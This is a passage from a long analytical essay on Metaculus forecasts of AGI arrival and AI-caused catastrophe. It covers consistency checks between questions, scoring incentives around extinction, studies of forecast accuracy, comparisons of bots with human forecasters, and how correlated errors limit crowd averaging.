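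Both readings could be right. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. The forecast's nine-month shift overnight in April 2022 looks like an overreaction to weak evidence, and its response in the spring of 2026 looks like an underreaction to strong evidence. However, the forecast has had only about five large swings since 2020, and very few forecasters took part in the first, so this explanation of the AGI dates is plausible but not established.

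## What the site's forecasts say about AI catastrophe

Metaculus's main forecasts about AI catastrophe are in the Ragnarök series, which a user called Tamay started in October 2018 and named after the end of the world in Norse myth. The series also covers nuclear war, engineered pathogens, climate change and several other dangers. Tamay's *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (2022) defines a catastrophe as a fall of at least 10% in the human population within five years, which would be more than 800 million people today. Alexander (2023), in *The Extinction Tournament*, wasn't sure that anything in recorded history would qualify. Genghis Khan's conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's people, but over decades. A "near extinction" is a catastrophe in which the population also falls by at least 95% within 25 years, which would leave about 400 million people.

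### Multiplying the forecasts

In autumn 2025, 413 forecasters on *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018) gave a 35% chance of a catastrophe from any cause. In June 2026, according to Metaculus, 468 forecasters gave a 25% chance that AI would be the cause if a catastrophe occurred, and 329 gave a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe would reduce the population by at least 95%. Multiplying these gives:

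AI catastrophe by 2100 = 0.35 × 0.25 = 8.8%

AI near extinction by 2100 = 0.35 × 0.25 × 0.30 = 2.6%

The 2.6% may be well below the average user's own estimate. Multiplying the three numbers would be exactly right for one person's beliefs, but these are medians from three overlapping groups of forecasters, taken months apart. People who worry about AI probably give high answers to all three questions, and multiplying the medians ignores that. Suppose one forecaster says 10%, 10% and 10%, and another says 60%, 50% and 90%. Multiplying each forecaster's own answers gives 0.1% and 27%, which average about 14%. Averaging their answers to each question first and then multiplying gives about 6%.

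It is also unclear what happens to the AI question if there is more than one catastrophe. A commenter on Tamay's post gave the example of a nuclear war in 2030 followed by an engineered pandemic in 2060.

About 26 of the 35 percentage points are for catastrophes that AI doesn't cause. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave 10% for an AI catastrophe of this size and 15% for one from any cause, assuming rapid AI progress by 2030. Metaculus users give an AI catastrophe about the same probability as those experts do, but they are far more worried about catastrophes from other causes.

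Forecasters also disagree widely. In earlier readings, the middle half of forecasts ran from 10% to 60% for any catastrophe, from 10% to 50% for AI as the cause, and from 13% to 86% for a 95% fall in population. A forecaster at the bottom of all three ranges would put the chance of AI causing near-extinction at 0.1%, and one at the top would put it at 26%.

### How much a small crowd can move

In October 2024, Tamay's page for the 95% question showed 68%, with 37% for AI as the cause and 30% for any catastrophe. Multiplied together, these gave 7.5%, almost three times the recent figure. Most of the fall since then came from the 95% question, which went from 68% with 226 forecasters to 57% with 230 and 45% with 241. Under the site's recency weights, the newest 15 of 241 forecasts hold about 41% of the weight. If those 15 were all below 45%, the median would drop below 45% as long as about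 15% of the older weight was also below 45%.

Linch, a forecaster quoted in the forum post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, thought one of their own comments had arguably moved the community's estimates by about 10%. About 1,900 people have forecast on the general AI question, nearly six times as many as on the 95% question. Many of the site's other questions about the aftermath of AGI have fewer than 50 forecasters.

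### Are the answers consistent?

| Question | Forecast | Forecasters | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans extinct before 2100 | 1% | about 1,800 | autumn 2025 |
| AI reduces the population below 5,000 before 2100 | 2% | 76 | autumn 2025 |
| Humans extinct five years after AGI | 1% | 168 | July–October 2026 |
| Existential risk from AGI, by arrival date | 15% to 50% | about 100 | before late 2025 |
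| Months from weak AGI to superintelligence | 28 (middle half 8 to 117) | 357 | July–October 2026 |

The Ragnarök chain gives a 2.6% chance of near extinction from AI alone, while jzima's *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017) stands at 1% for extinction from any cause. Both can be right, because 400 million survivors could rebuild. On a related question, 44 forecasters gave a 22% chance that humanity would die out within 20 years of falling below 400 million. Multiplying 2.6% by 22% gives about a 0.6% chance of extinction following an AI catastrophe, which is below the 1% forecast for all causes.

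These forecasts used to be much less consistent with each other. *Is it so much to ask* criticized the site for giving extinction a 0.3% chance while the Ragnarök questions, with all causes added together, implied a 12% chance that the population would fall by 95%. Both could be right only if about one in 40 such falls ended in extinction. The retired, skill-weighted Metaculus Prediction implied a 3.7% chance of such a fall, which made the ratio about one in 12. Someone who fears AI would find either ratio hard to accept because, as Alexander pointed out, an AI might deliberately hunt down survivors.

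The forecasts of extinction soon after AGI are less consistent. On will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024), the latest forecast is 1%, the same as for the whole period to 2100. But 71 forecasters, asked when the last human would die if AI caused extinction before 2300, gave a median of February 2046, with a middle half from May 2033 to 2086. If AGI arrives in April 2030, then by those dates less than a third of the risk falls in the first five years and at least three-quarters falls before 2100. So a 1% risk within five years would imply at least 2.6% by 2100. Rounding and different groups of forecasters could explain much of this gap. The five-year question is also scheduled to resolve on January 1, 2036, so it covers the full five years only if AGI arrives by the end of 2030.

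The site's extinction forecasts differ most from those in *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on* (2022), which has a separate forecast of existential risk for each period when AGI might arrive. At one point, users put the risk at 50% if AGI arrived between 2025 and 2029, 28% in the 2030s, 16% between 2040 and 2059, and 15% in the rest of the century. Even the lowest of these is several times any of the site's figures for extinction.

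Part of the explanation is that "existential" covers more than extinction. The usual definition includes any permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as everyone living on under an AI they can never remove. But if the risk is 15% and the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity is 9%, at least two in five existential catastrophes would have to happen without killing that many people. A simpler explanation is that the roughly 100 people who answered the existential-risk question are more worried about AI than the 1,800 who answered the extinction question. The existential-risk question grew out of a forum discussion, *Forecasting thread*, in which one participant's estimates of the risk ran from 65% if AGI arrived before 2025 down to 45% if it arrived after 2060.

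The median also obscures a deep split among forecasters. When 44 people had forecast on *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, the median was 1% and the average was 19.1%. Half the crowd was therefore at 1% or less and the other half averaged about 37%, so the high answers came from a substantial part of the crowd, not a few outliers.

### After AGI

The latest median forecast on casens's *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021) is a gap of 28 months between weak AGI and superintelligence, which would leave little time to learn from the first systems before much stronger ones exist. Forecasters put a 25% chance on a gap of about eight months or less and a 25% chance on one of nearly ten years or more. They earlier put a 12% chance on a gap of more than 50 years.

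Adding 28 months to the weak question's date at the time, September 2027, gives superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the general AI question's date of November 2030. This gap is mostly a mistake in the arithmetic. Both forecasts have long tails towards later dates, so the median of their sum is later than the sum of their medians, and falls around 2032 if the two are independent. Some of the gap could be real, because a superintelligent program might exist before a robot had built the model Ferrari that the general AI question requires.

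This gap also affects the five-year extinction question. Forecasters see a more than one-in-three chance that superintelligence will arrive over five years after weak AGI. If the extinction question uses a similarly modest definition of AGI, it could resolve before the most dangerous systems exist.

Forecasts for other questions in the series *Five Years After AGI* (2024) describe a fairly familiar world. In the July–October 2026 reading, Metaculus users expected annual world economic growth of 7.4%, about twice the recent rate, and a population of 8.79 billion. They expected 40% of Americans of working age to have jobs, compared with about 60% in recent years, and gave a 4.5% chance that someone would have uploaded a human mind to a computer. Only 28 to 85 people answered each question. Unless a question specifies otherwise, the series assumes that AGI hasn't caused extinction, so the population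 forecast isn't evidence that forecasters expect humanity to survive.

### No points after extinction

A forecaster who gave extinction a low probability and turned out to be wrong would never lose any points, because nobody would be left to keep score. Let q be the forecaster's true belief that humans will go extinct and p the forecast. With the site's log score:

expected score if someone keeps score either way = q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

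expected score if nobody keeps score after extinction = (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

Under the ordinary scoring rule, a forecaster's expected score is highest when they enter the probability they believe. If the score in the event of extinction doesn't count, the expected score keeps rising as the forecast falls, so a person who only wants points should enter the site's minimum of 0.1%, whatever they believe. For someone who thinks extinction has a 10% chance, and ignoring early closure, the ordinary rule gives an expected 53 Baseline points for entering 10% and roughly zero for entering 0.1%. When extinction doesn't count, the expected scores are 76 for entering 10% and 90 for entering 0.1%.

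One user wrote on the extinction question that the best strategy was to give the lowest possible probability, and called the comment "pseudo humorous". Another forecaster, commenting on Tamay's post, thought that some users took such remarks seriously, and warned readers not to defer to the site on these questions.

But the temptation is tiny for a question that resolves in 2100. A reply to that warning estimated a 6% chance that Metaculus will still exist then, a 1% chance that a given user will be alive and a 15% chance that such a user would still care about the points. Multiplied together, these give a chance of about one in 10,000, so the extra 14 points are worth around a thousandth of a point today. The warning applies more strongly to extinction five years after AGI, since most current users can expect to be alive in 2036.

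The forecasts show only weak signs of gaming. When 1,285 people had forecast on extinction before 2100, the lower end of the middle half of forecasts was 0.1%, the minimum, so about a quarter of the weight was there. Someone maximising points would answer 0.1%, but so would anyone who sincerely thinks the chance of extinction is below one in 1,000. The 95% question is a better test. If an AI catastrophe killed 95% of people, hardly anyone would be left to collect points, so forecasters have nearly the same reason to answer low. Yet the forecast was 68% in 2024, and even when it was 45%, the lower end of the middle half was 13%, far above the minimum.

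A few dishonest users also can't move a median very far. If people gaming the extinction question held 10% of the weight, the headline forecast would be the 44th percentile of the honest forecasts instead of the 50th.

Forecasters also give low probabilities when their incentives are different. Alexander discussed a 2022 tournament that mostly paid for other things, such as persuasive arguments and correct guesses about other people's forecasts (reciprocal scoring). Its superforecasters still put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at only 0.4%. He thought that at some point we have to trust people with good records to give their honest impressions. This seems right for most Metaculus users too, since they have little to gain from lying.

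Forecasters can answer honestly and still be inaccurate. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. They wanted forecasters to practise on simulated worlds before judging probabilities below 1%. Metaculus users have usually had no such practice when they choose between 0.1% and 1%, a tenfold difference.

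The best defence of these numbers is that people can check them. The warning on Tamay's post conceded that Metaculus is unusually public and quantitative, and that other sources may have larger errors that nobody can see. Anyone can multiply the Ragnarök forecasts and find that they were once inconsistent with the extinction forecast. An expert's description of the risk as "remote" is too vague to check against an earlier estimate in this way.

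People need to know the reasons for a forecast, though, before they can argue with it. The organiser of the five-year series worked at Metaculus at the time and put the chance of doom at around 60%. In *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*, the organiser advised readers to basically defer to the crowd on short-term geopolitics, but to look at forecasters' reasoning before giving much weight to certain long-term forecasts. By June 2026, the question on AI as the cause of a catastrophe had received 45 comments in nearly eight years, and the general AI question had 654.

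## How accurate the forecasts on AI have been

More than 9,000 Metaculus questions have resolved, and well over 100 of those were about AI.

Across all subjects, the record is good. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* noted that in early 2023 the site's track-record page gave the Community Prediction a Brier score of 0.126. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who only ever answered 15% or 85% would score about the same. According to Metaculus, about 70% of the questions on its main feed resolve "no", so a person who answered 30% to everything would score 0.21, which is much worse.

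The record on AI is harder to judge because the studies are small and cover different sets of questions, and the early ones differ on the direction of the errors.

### Studies up to 2023

The AI Index, a Stanford project that publishes yearly statistics on AI, ran a tournament with Metaculus in 2018 and 2019. The tournament's 100 questions drew 2,700 predictions. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) reports a mean Brier score of 0.146 on the questions that had resolved. That is almost as good as the site's overall score, though the first questions to resolve are usually those with the nearest deadlines, which tend to be easier. The paper also notes that researchers drop a test once it becomes too easy, which makes long-term progress hard to track.

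Around the start of 2020, Metaculus put another set of AI questions to a mix of its top forecasters and AI safety experts. By mid-2023, 34 of the questions had resolved, and *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found no sign that the forecasts were biased towards faster or slower progress. In July 2021, the forecaster Charles Dillon examined 64 resolved AI questions and found weak, inconclusive evidence that people had expected faster progress than occurred.

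Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examined the accuracy of AI forecasts in an essay for the site, *How good were our AI timeline predictions so far?* The EA Forum dates the essay to April 10, 2022, two days before Leong reported the six-year drop in the weak AGI date, so it could only judge forecasts from before the period when they moved most.

By early 2023 critics were calling the crowd's AI forecasts "near chance", citing a Brier score of 0.237 on some of the yes-or-no questions. In May 2023 Metaculus replied with an analysis of every resolved question in its AI categories, 64 of them yes-or-no and 88 about dates or quantities. On the yes-or-no questions, the Community Prediction scored 0.207 and the Metaculus Prediction, which still existed then, scored 0.182.

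To test whether the crowd's score of 0.207 was bad, Metaculus assumed the crowd's probabilities were exactly right and simulated outcomes for the 64 questions many times. Nearly a quarter of the simulated scores were worse than 0.207. The real score therefore gives little reason to think the crowd was miscalibrated, but it doesn't show that the forecasts were informative either. If 70% of the AI questions also resolved "no", a forecaster who gave every question a 30% chance of resolving "yes" would have scored about the same as the crowd.

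For dates and quantities, Metaculus used the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to a range of possible answers. The analysts rescaled the range to run from 0 to 1. At each point, they took the forecast probability that the answer would lie at or below that point and calculated its Brier score, then averaged the scores across the range. The crowd scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that treats every answer in the range as equally likely.

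A gap that big is very unlikely to be luck, but a flat curve, which gives every score from 0% to 100% the same probability, is easy to beat. Anyone who has seen last year's result on an AI test knows that some scores are more likely than others this year. Extending last year's trend would have been much harder to beat.

Metaculus also warned that its AI categories mix questions about the abilities of AI systems with questions about topics such as new laws, company funding and the popularity of research fields. A forecaster can predict all of these well and still be wrong about AGI.

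Prieto examined these subjects separately, using a tournament that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. It had 111 questions about outcomes between six months and more than six years away, and 69 had resolved by June 2023. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, and had overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out, so the forecasts showed no bias overall.

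The underestimates matter more for AGI, partly because some of the computing questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with training AI.

The forecasters in this tournament were also overconfident. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in five of the true values that fall below their median should also fall below their 10% point. In Prieto's data, more than half did. About 70% of the forecasts beat a flat curve, but the average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on the site. Prize money evidently didn't make the forecasters accurate, although these questions may have been harder than others on the site.

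### Benchmarks that fell early

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict AI models' scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, the multiple-choice exam in Barnett's AGI question. The forecasters expected the best model to get about 13% on MATH by June 2022, but it got 50%.

Steinhardt ran a second contest for 2023, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters underestimated progress again, even though they knew about the first result. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated in these contests, while the superforecasters at the company Hypermind missed by the widest margins.

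This is the most favourable evidence about the Metaculus crowd on AI, because it compares several groups on the same questions. However, it covers only a handful of benchmarks, and a group can forecast more accurately than the others and still expect slower progress than actually occurs.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest test of experts against superforecasters was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), whose extinction forecasts Alexander discussed. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants first forecast alone, then argued in teams and revised their answers.

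Two of the questions were about the arrival of AGI. For one, participants gave a date for "advanced AI", meaning a single system that could do four tasks. These were close to Barnett's list on Metaculus, with Montezuma's Revenge in place of the Ferrari. The other question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of the book *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI existed. Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute, gives these medians:

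| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| 90% range for that date | 2035 to 2120 | 2029 to 2097 | 2029 to 2100 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |

Only about 33 superforecasters and nine AI experts gave a date, and five AI experts answered the question about Bostrom. When the tournament ended on October 31, 2022, the Metaculus forecast for the weak question was 2028, more than 30 years earlier than the superforecasters' date for a somewhat harder set of tasks. One XPT team suggested deferring somewhat to the Metaculus dates because the site had "a solid track record of accuracy".

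The superforecasters' answers also depended heavily on the definition of AGI. In a survey after the tournament, 78 of them gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or change the world as much. The smaller group had given a 50% chance that a system would do the four tasks by 2060. These answers could be consistent if superforecasters thought that an AI could pass the tests and still be far from replacing all human labour.

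None of these dates can be marked right or wrong yet. But by mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* includes the probabilities that each group had given to four AI results that came true:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
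| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results weren't independent, because a single mistake, such as underestimating how much language models would gain from more computing power, could produce all four misses. If they had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about one in 500 by the experts'. The results are strong evidence that both groups were wrong about AI in those years, but much weaker evidence of a permanent bias.

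The experts did better on AI but not across the tournament. On all resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which is within the range of chance. Climate technology may help to explain this, because the optimism about technology that helped the experts on AI hurt them there. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did.

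Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which is a good argument for a site like Metaculus, but the median still didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

### Eighteen months of AI progress

In the most recent comparison, from October 2026, Todd looked at what different groups had expected over the previous year and a half. Many of the forecasts come from LEAP, a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and scored his own answers too.

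| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd, above most of the panel: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd, well above average: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most of the panel: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
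| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most of the panel: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated the speed of AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. The leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that many readers thought wildly fast, has been one of the most accurate forecasts, and events have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed it described.

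The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an important open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median estimate was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium problems. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

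Todd traces his errors to two causes. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether that would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. If scores are doubling at regular intervals, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, even though it looks tiny.

The comparison is limited because Todd chose the items, and most of them reflect the same burst of progress. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. Prieto had found a similar pattern three years earlier, with AI beating expectations on tests but falling short of them, or roughly meeting them, elsewhere. Todd's list differs in that revenue and the use of AI at work also grew faster than most forecasters had expected.

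A crude way to correct the Metaculus date would be to halve the remaining time, since the panel's three-hour task arrived in roughly half the time the panel had allowed (if the forecast dates from August 2025). In early December 2026, 40 months remained until April 15, 2030. Halving that to 20 months would give an earlier date of August 2028.

There are good reasons not to move Metaculus's date for general AI earlier just because past forecasts underestimated AI progress. The site's users have seen those misses, and they moved the date almost three years earlier in the second half of 2026, so they may already have made much of the correction. The remaining tasks also include building a model car, while the evidence of underestimation comes mainly from mathematics, programming and exams. Still, if the date is wrong, it is probably too late rather than too early, at least for the parts of the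 question that involve only software.

### Machine forecasters

Since 2024 Metaculus has run tournaments for AI programs, or bots, in a series now named FutureEval. Ten professional forecasters ("Pros"), whom the company picks for their track records, answer some of the same questions, and the bots can't see their answers. In spring 2026, according to Metaculus, 173 bots answered 297 questions and the Pros answered 99 of them. One question was how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

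Metaculus then selects the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros skipped. It combines their forecasts into one, usually by taking the median, does the same for the Pros, and compares the two teams on the shared questions. If Metaculus chose the bots by their results on the shared questions, the team would include bots that had merely been lucky on them.

The comparison uses log scores, so zero means the teams did equally well. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave the true outcome about 82% as much probability as the Pros did. The table's early rounds come from *AI forecasting in 2026*, and the latest from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

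| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Autumn 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Early 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Spring 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6 |

(Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer result, and the last interval follows from it.) The bots showed no clear improvement for a year and then nearly closed the gap. The teams are now too close to separate with this number of questions, but that doesn't prove they are equal.

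The best individual people kept a small lead for longer. In spring 2026, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, but by summer only four did. Adding more bots to the team didn't help, as all 274 summer bots together scored −12.08, so the usual advice to average as many forecasts as possible fails when most of the forecasters are poor.

Anyone can enter the Metaculus Cup, where bots compete with the site's ordinary users. In the spring 2026 cup, a simple bot run by Metaculus came 33rd of 1,130. That rank overstates its performance, because many people answer only a few questions. Among the 54 entrants who had forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, the bot also came 33rd. A more elaborate bot from the company Preseen came third. On August 20, a bot named laertes led the summer cup with 661 points, 40 ahead of the best human, according to de Neufville. The Economist reported in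 September that AI now beats some of the best human forecasters, and Alexander cites its article as a source on the cup.

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, compares AI with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). They extended the trend and projected parity in November 2026. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems were statistically level with the superforecasters. One of them, from Cassi AI, ranked higher on the market questions, which more often need judgment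 about unusual events.

Good Judgment, the company that employs the superforecasters, disagreed. Its *Not So Fast* objected that the institute compares machines that keep improving with human scores from a single round in 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here, but the objection is correct. The institute had listed the same problem among its caveats and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. FutureEval avoids the problem because its Pros answer the same questions as the bots in the same season, and it also found near-parity in 2026.

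Dominus (2026) pointed out in *The copier line* that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price along with each market question. Of the 527 forecasters it had tested by August, human or machine, none had demonstrably beaten that price. A program that copied the price would look very skilled. Matching superforecasters on these questions may therefore mainly show that a system can tell when to keep the market price.

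### What the machines haven't shown

Nearly all this evidence concerns questions that resolve within months. Asking an AI in 2026 to forecast the period from 2010 to 2020 would give immediate results, but it wouldn't be a fair test of long-range forecasting because the model has read about that period. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment in which researchers told models to pretend that they didn't know what had happened, and the instruction didn't work. Even a search restricted to old articles can let later facts through. A fair test needs either a model whose training data stop before the forecast period begins or a long wait for new forecasts to resolve.

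Alexander also reports that AI systems did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before his November 2026 article. The researchers he spoke to thought the systems had improved since but were still behind the top superforecasters. They expected a better measurement within a few months.

People often use conditional forecasts to learn about causes, which is harder still. In Alexander's example, a bad economy in 2027 may be more likely if Democrats win in 2026, but only because a bad economy helped them win. Similarly, Metaculus forecasts gave a 50% existential risk if AGI arrived in the late 2020s and 15% if it arrived after 2060, but this doesn't mean that delaying AGI by 40 years would cut the risk by 35 percentage points. AGI may arrive late because it turns out to need a slower and more controllable technology,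 and a government that delayed the fast kind wouldn't get that benefit.

The institute is testing AI on causal questions with Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. Unlike with a real election, researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see what difference it makes. Alexander grants that the real world is harder to forecast than a game, but he hopes that the drop in accuracy from ordinary to causal questions will be similar in both.

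The third gap is AI progress itself. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year. OpenAI published its solution to one within a few months. A single miss at 5% proves little, and some of the experts Alexander consulted didn't think forecasters had a special problem with AI. But an AI that learned to forecast from human writing could easily have learned the same excessive caution. If so, the bots' AGI dates wouldn't be an independent check on the Metaculus crowd.

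### From months to years

Some forecasting skills should carry over to a date years away. A person who has learned what 90% confidence feels like will probably give a wider range for AGI, one that better reflects their uncertainty, than someone who has never checked their forecasts against outcomes. It also helps, however far off the date is, to look up how often similar things have happened and to notice when two of one's own answers contradict each other.

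Other habits that work for short-term questions may work badly for long-term ones. Metaculus instructs its own bots to lean towards the status quo, on the grounds that change is usually slow. This is good advice for questions about the next three months. In the spring 2025 bot tournament, 80% of the yes-or-no questions resolved "no". But much of the status quo will change over ten years, and AI has been changing faster than that.

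Short-range scores also contain surprisingly little information about long-range dates. Suppose one forecaster thinks that AGI has a 1% chance of arriving in any given month, and another thinks 2%. If both are asked about next month, their answers look nearly identical. Their median dates are far apart:

median wait at 1% a month = ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 = 69 months

median wait at 2% a month = ln 0.5 / ln 0.98 = 34 months

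Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving in any given month and a second gives it 2%. If 1% is correct, the second forecaster's Brier score will be worse by only 0.0001 on average. Telling the two apart with reasonable confidence would take about 1,600 independent questions of this kind, or more than 130 years of monthly ones. A forecaster can therefore score very well for months and still be wrong by a factor of two about the time left until AGI.

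The XPT was partly meant to test whether short-range accuracy could identify the people to trust about the distant future. It couldn't, because the correlations between participants' scores on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. Accurate forecasters disagreed about the risks much as inaccurate ones did, so choosing the accurate ones wouldn't have resolved the disagreement. Skill may still help over long periods, but nobody knows yet whose long-term estimates are right.

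Direct evidence about long-range forecasts is scarce. Prieto found that forecasts in the AI tournament were no less accurate for questions about two years ahead than for questions less than a year ahead, but two years is still short. Tetlock and three colleagues published a longer test in 2023, using forecasts that specialists and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. The specialists were better at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change. So knowledge of a subject can help over decades in some fields. But nuclear programmes are slow and need large factories, and neither is obviously true of the next advance in AI software.

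The next batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030, when forecasters will get their first scores on AI questions they answered eight years earlier. One question is whether Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. If he has, the AI experts, who gave this a 9% chance, will score better than the superforecasters, who gave it 1%, though there were only five experts.

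## Who makes the forecasts, and how other groups answer

About 1,900 people have forecast on Barnett's general AI question, but outsiders know little about them. In March 2023 christian, a Metaculus employee, used the EA Forum to announce the site's first user survey in nearly three years and promised to share what the company learned. Metaculus doesn't seem to have published a breakdown of its users by country, age or profession, so it is unclear how many of the AGI forecasters build AI for a living.

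Indirect evidence links Metaculus's forecasters to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and counts AI among the main threats to humanity, and to the overlapping rationalist community around LessWrong. Metaculus names effective altruism as one of its six focus areas, alongside subjects like health and geopolitics, and tells its essay writers that the best essays will be shared with that community. Most of its known grants came from funders close to the movement. The user survey went out on the movement's forum, so its results would probably have overstated the connection.

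None of this gives a percentage, and many people who forecast elections on the site may never have heard of effective altruism. But users choose their questions, and someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to keep returning to a page about it. This selection probably makes the date earlier than a random sample of equally skilled forecasters would. It happens outside Metaculus too. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, about 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and the experts expected advanced AI 14 years sooner.

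It is also hard to tell how many of the 1,900 keep their forecasts up to date. Comments give a rough idea of activity. The general question had 626 comments in mid-October 2025, 654 in June 2026 and 686 in late 2026, so it gained 28 in eight months and then 32 in about five months, while the date moved almost three years earlier. On Anthony's weak AGI question, which had about 1,700 forecasters, the most popular "key factor" had 27 votes in October 2025. People can update without commenting or voting, so the number of active forecasters could be much higher. Still, my best guess from these figures is that a small group forecasts regularly and many others came only once.

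### Errors that averaging can't remove

Suppose that each of n forecasters misses the true date by an error with standard deviation σ (roughly, the size of a typical miss), and that the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. If ρ is 0, one person's error tells us nothing about anyone else's. If it is 1, everybody makes the same error. Adding up the errors gives n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

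variance of the average = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

The second term shrinks as the crowd grows, but the first doesn't. It is the systematic error that Aguirre talked about in 2016.

If 1,900 forecasters each have a typical error of 10 years and their errors are independent, their average will typically be off by 10/√1,900 years, which is less than three months. If the correlation between their errors is 0.25, the average will typically be off by five years, the same as the average of four independent forecasters. Adding another million forecasters with the same correlation won't noticeably reduce that error.

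The site's recency weights matter much less than this. They make a crowd of N worth about 4√N equally weighted forecasters, or about 174 here. With independent errors, that raises the typical miss from three months to nine. With a correlation of 0.25, it goes from 5.00 years to 5.04. (The formula is for a plain average, while Metaculus reads a median from a combined curve, but if everyone's date is five years too late then so is the median.)

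Nobody knows ρ for AGI dates, because estimating it requires many settled questions and AGI will arrive only once, but ρ is surely well above zero. A commenter on *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* gave the extreme example of someone investigating whether the earth is flat by reading only flat-earth websites. This person gets further from the truth the more carefully they update. The commenter thought a milder version of this problem might explain why Metaculus had done worse on AI than on other subjects.

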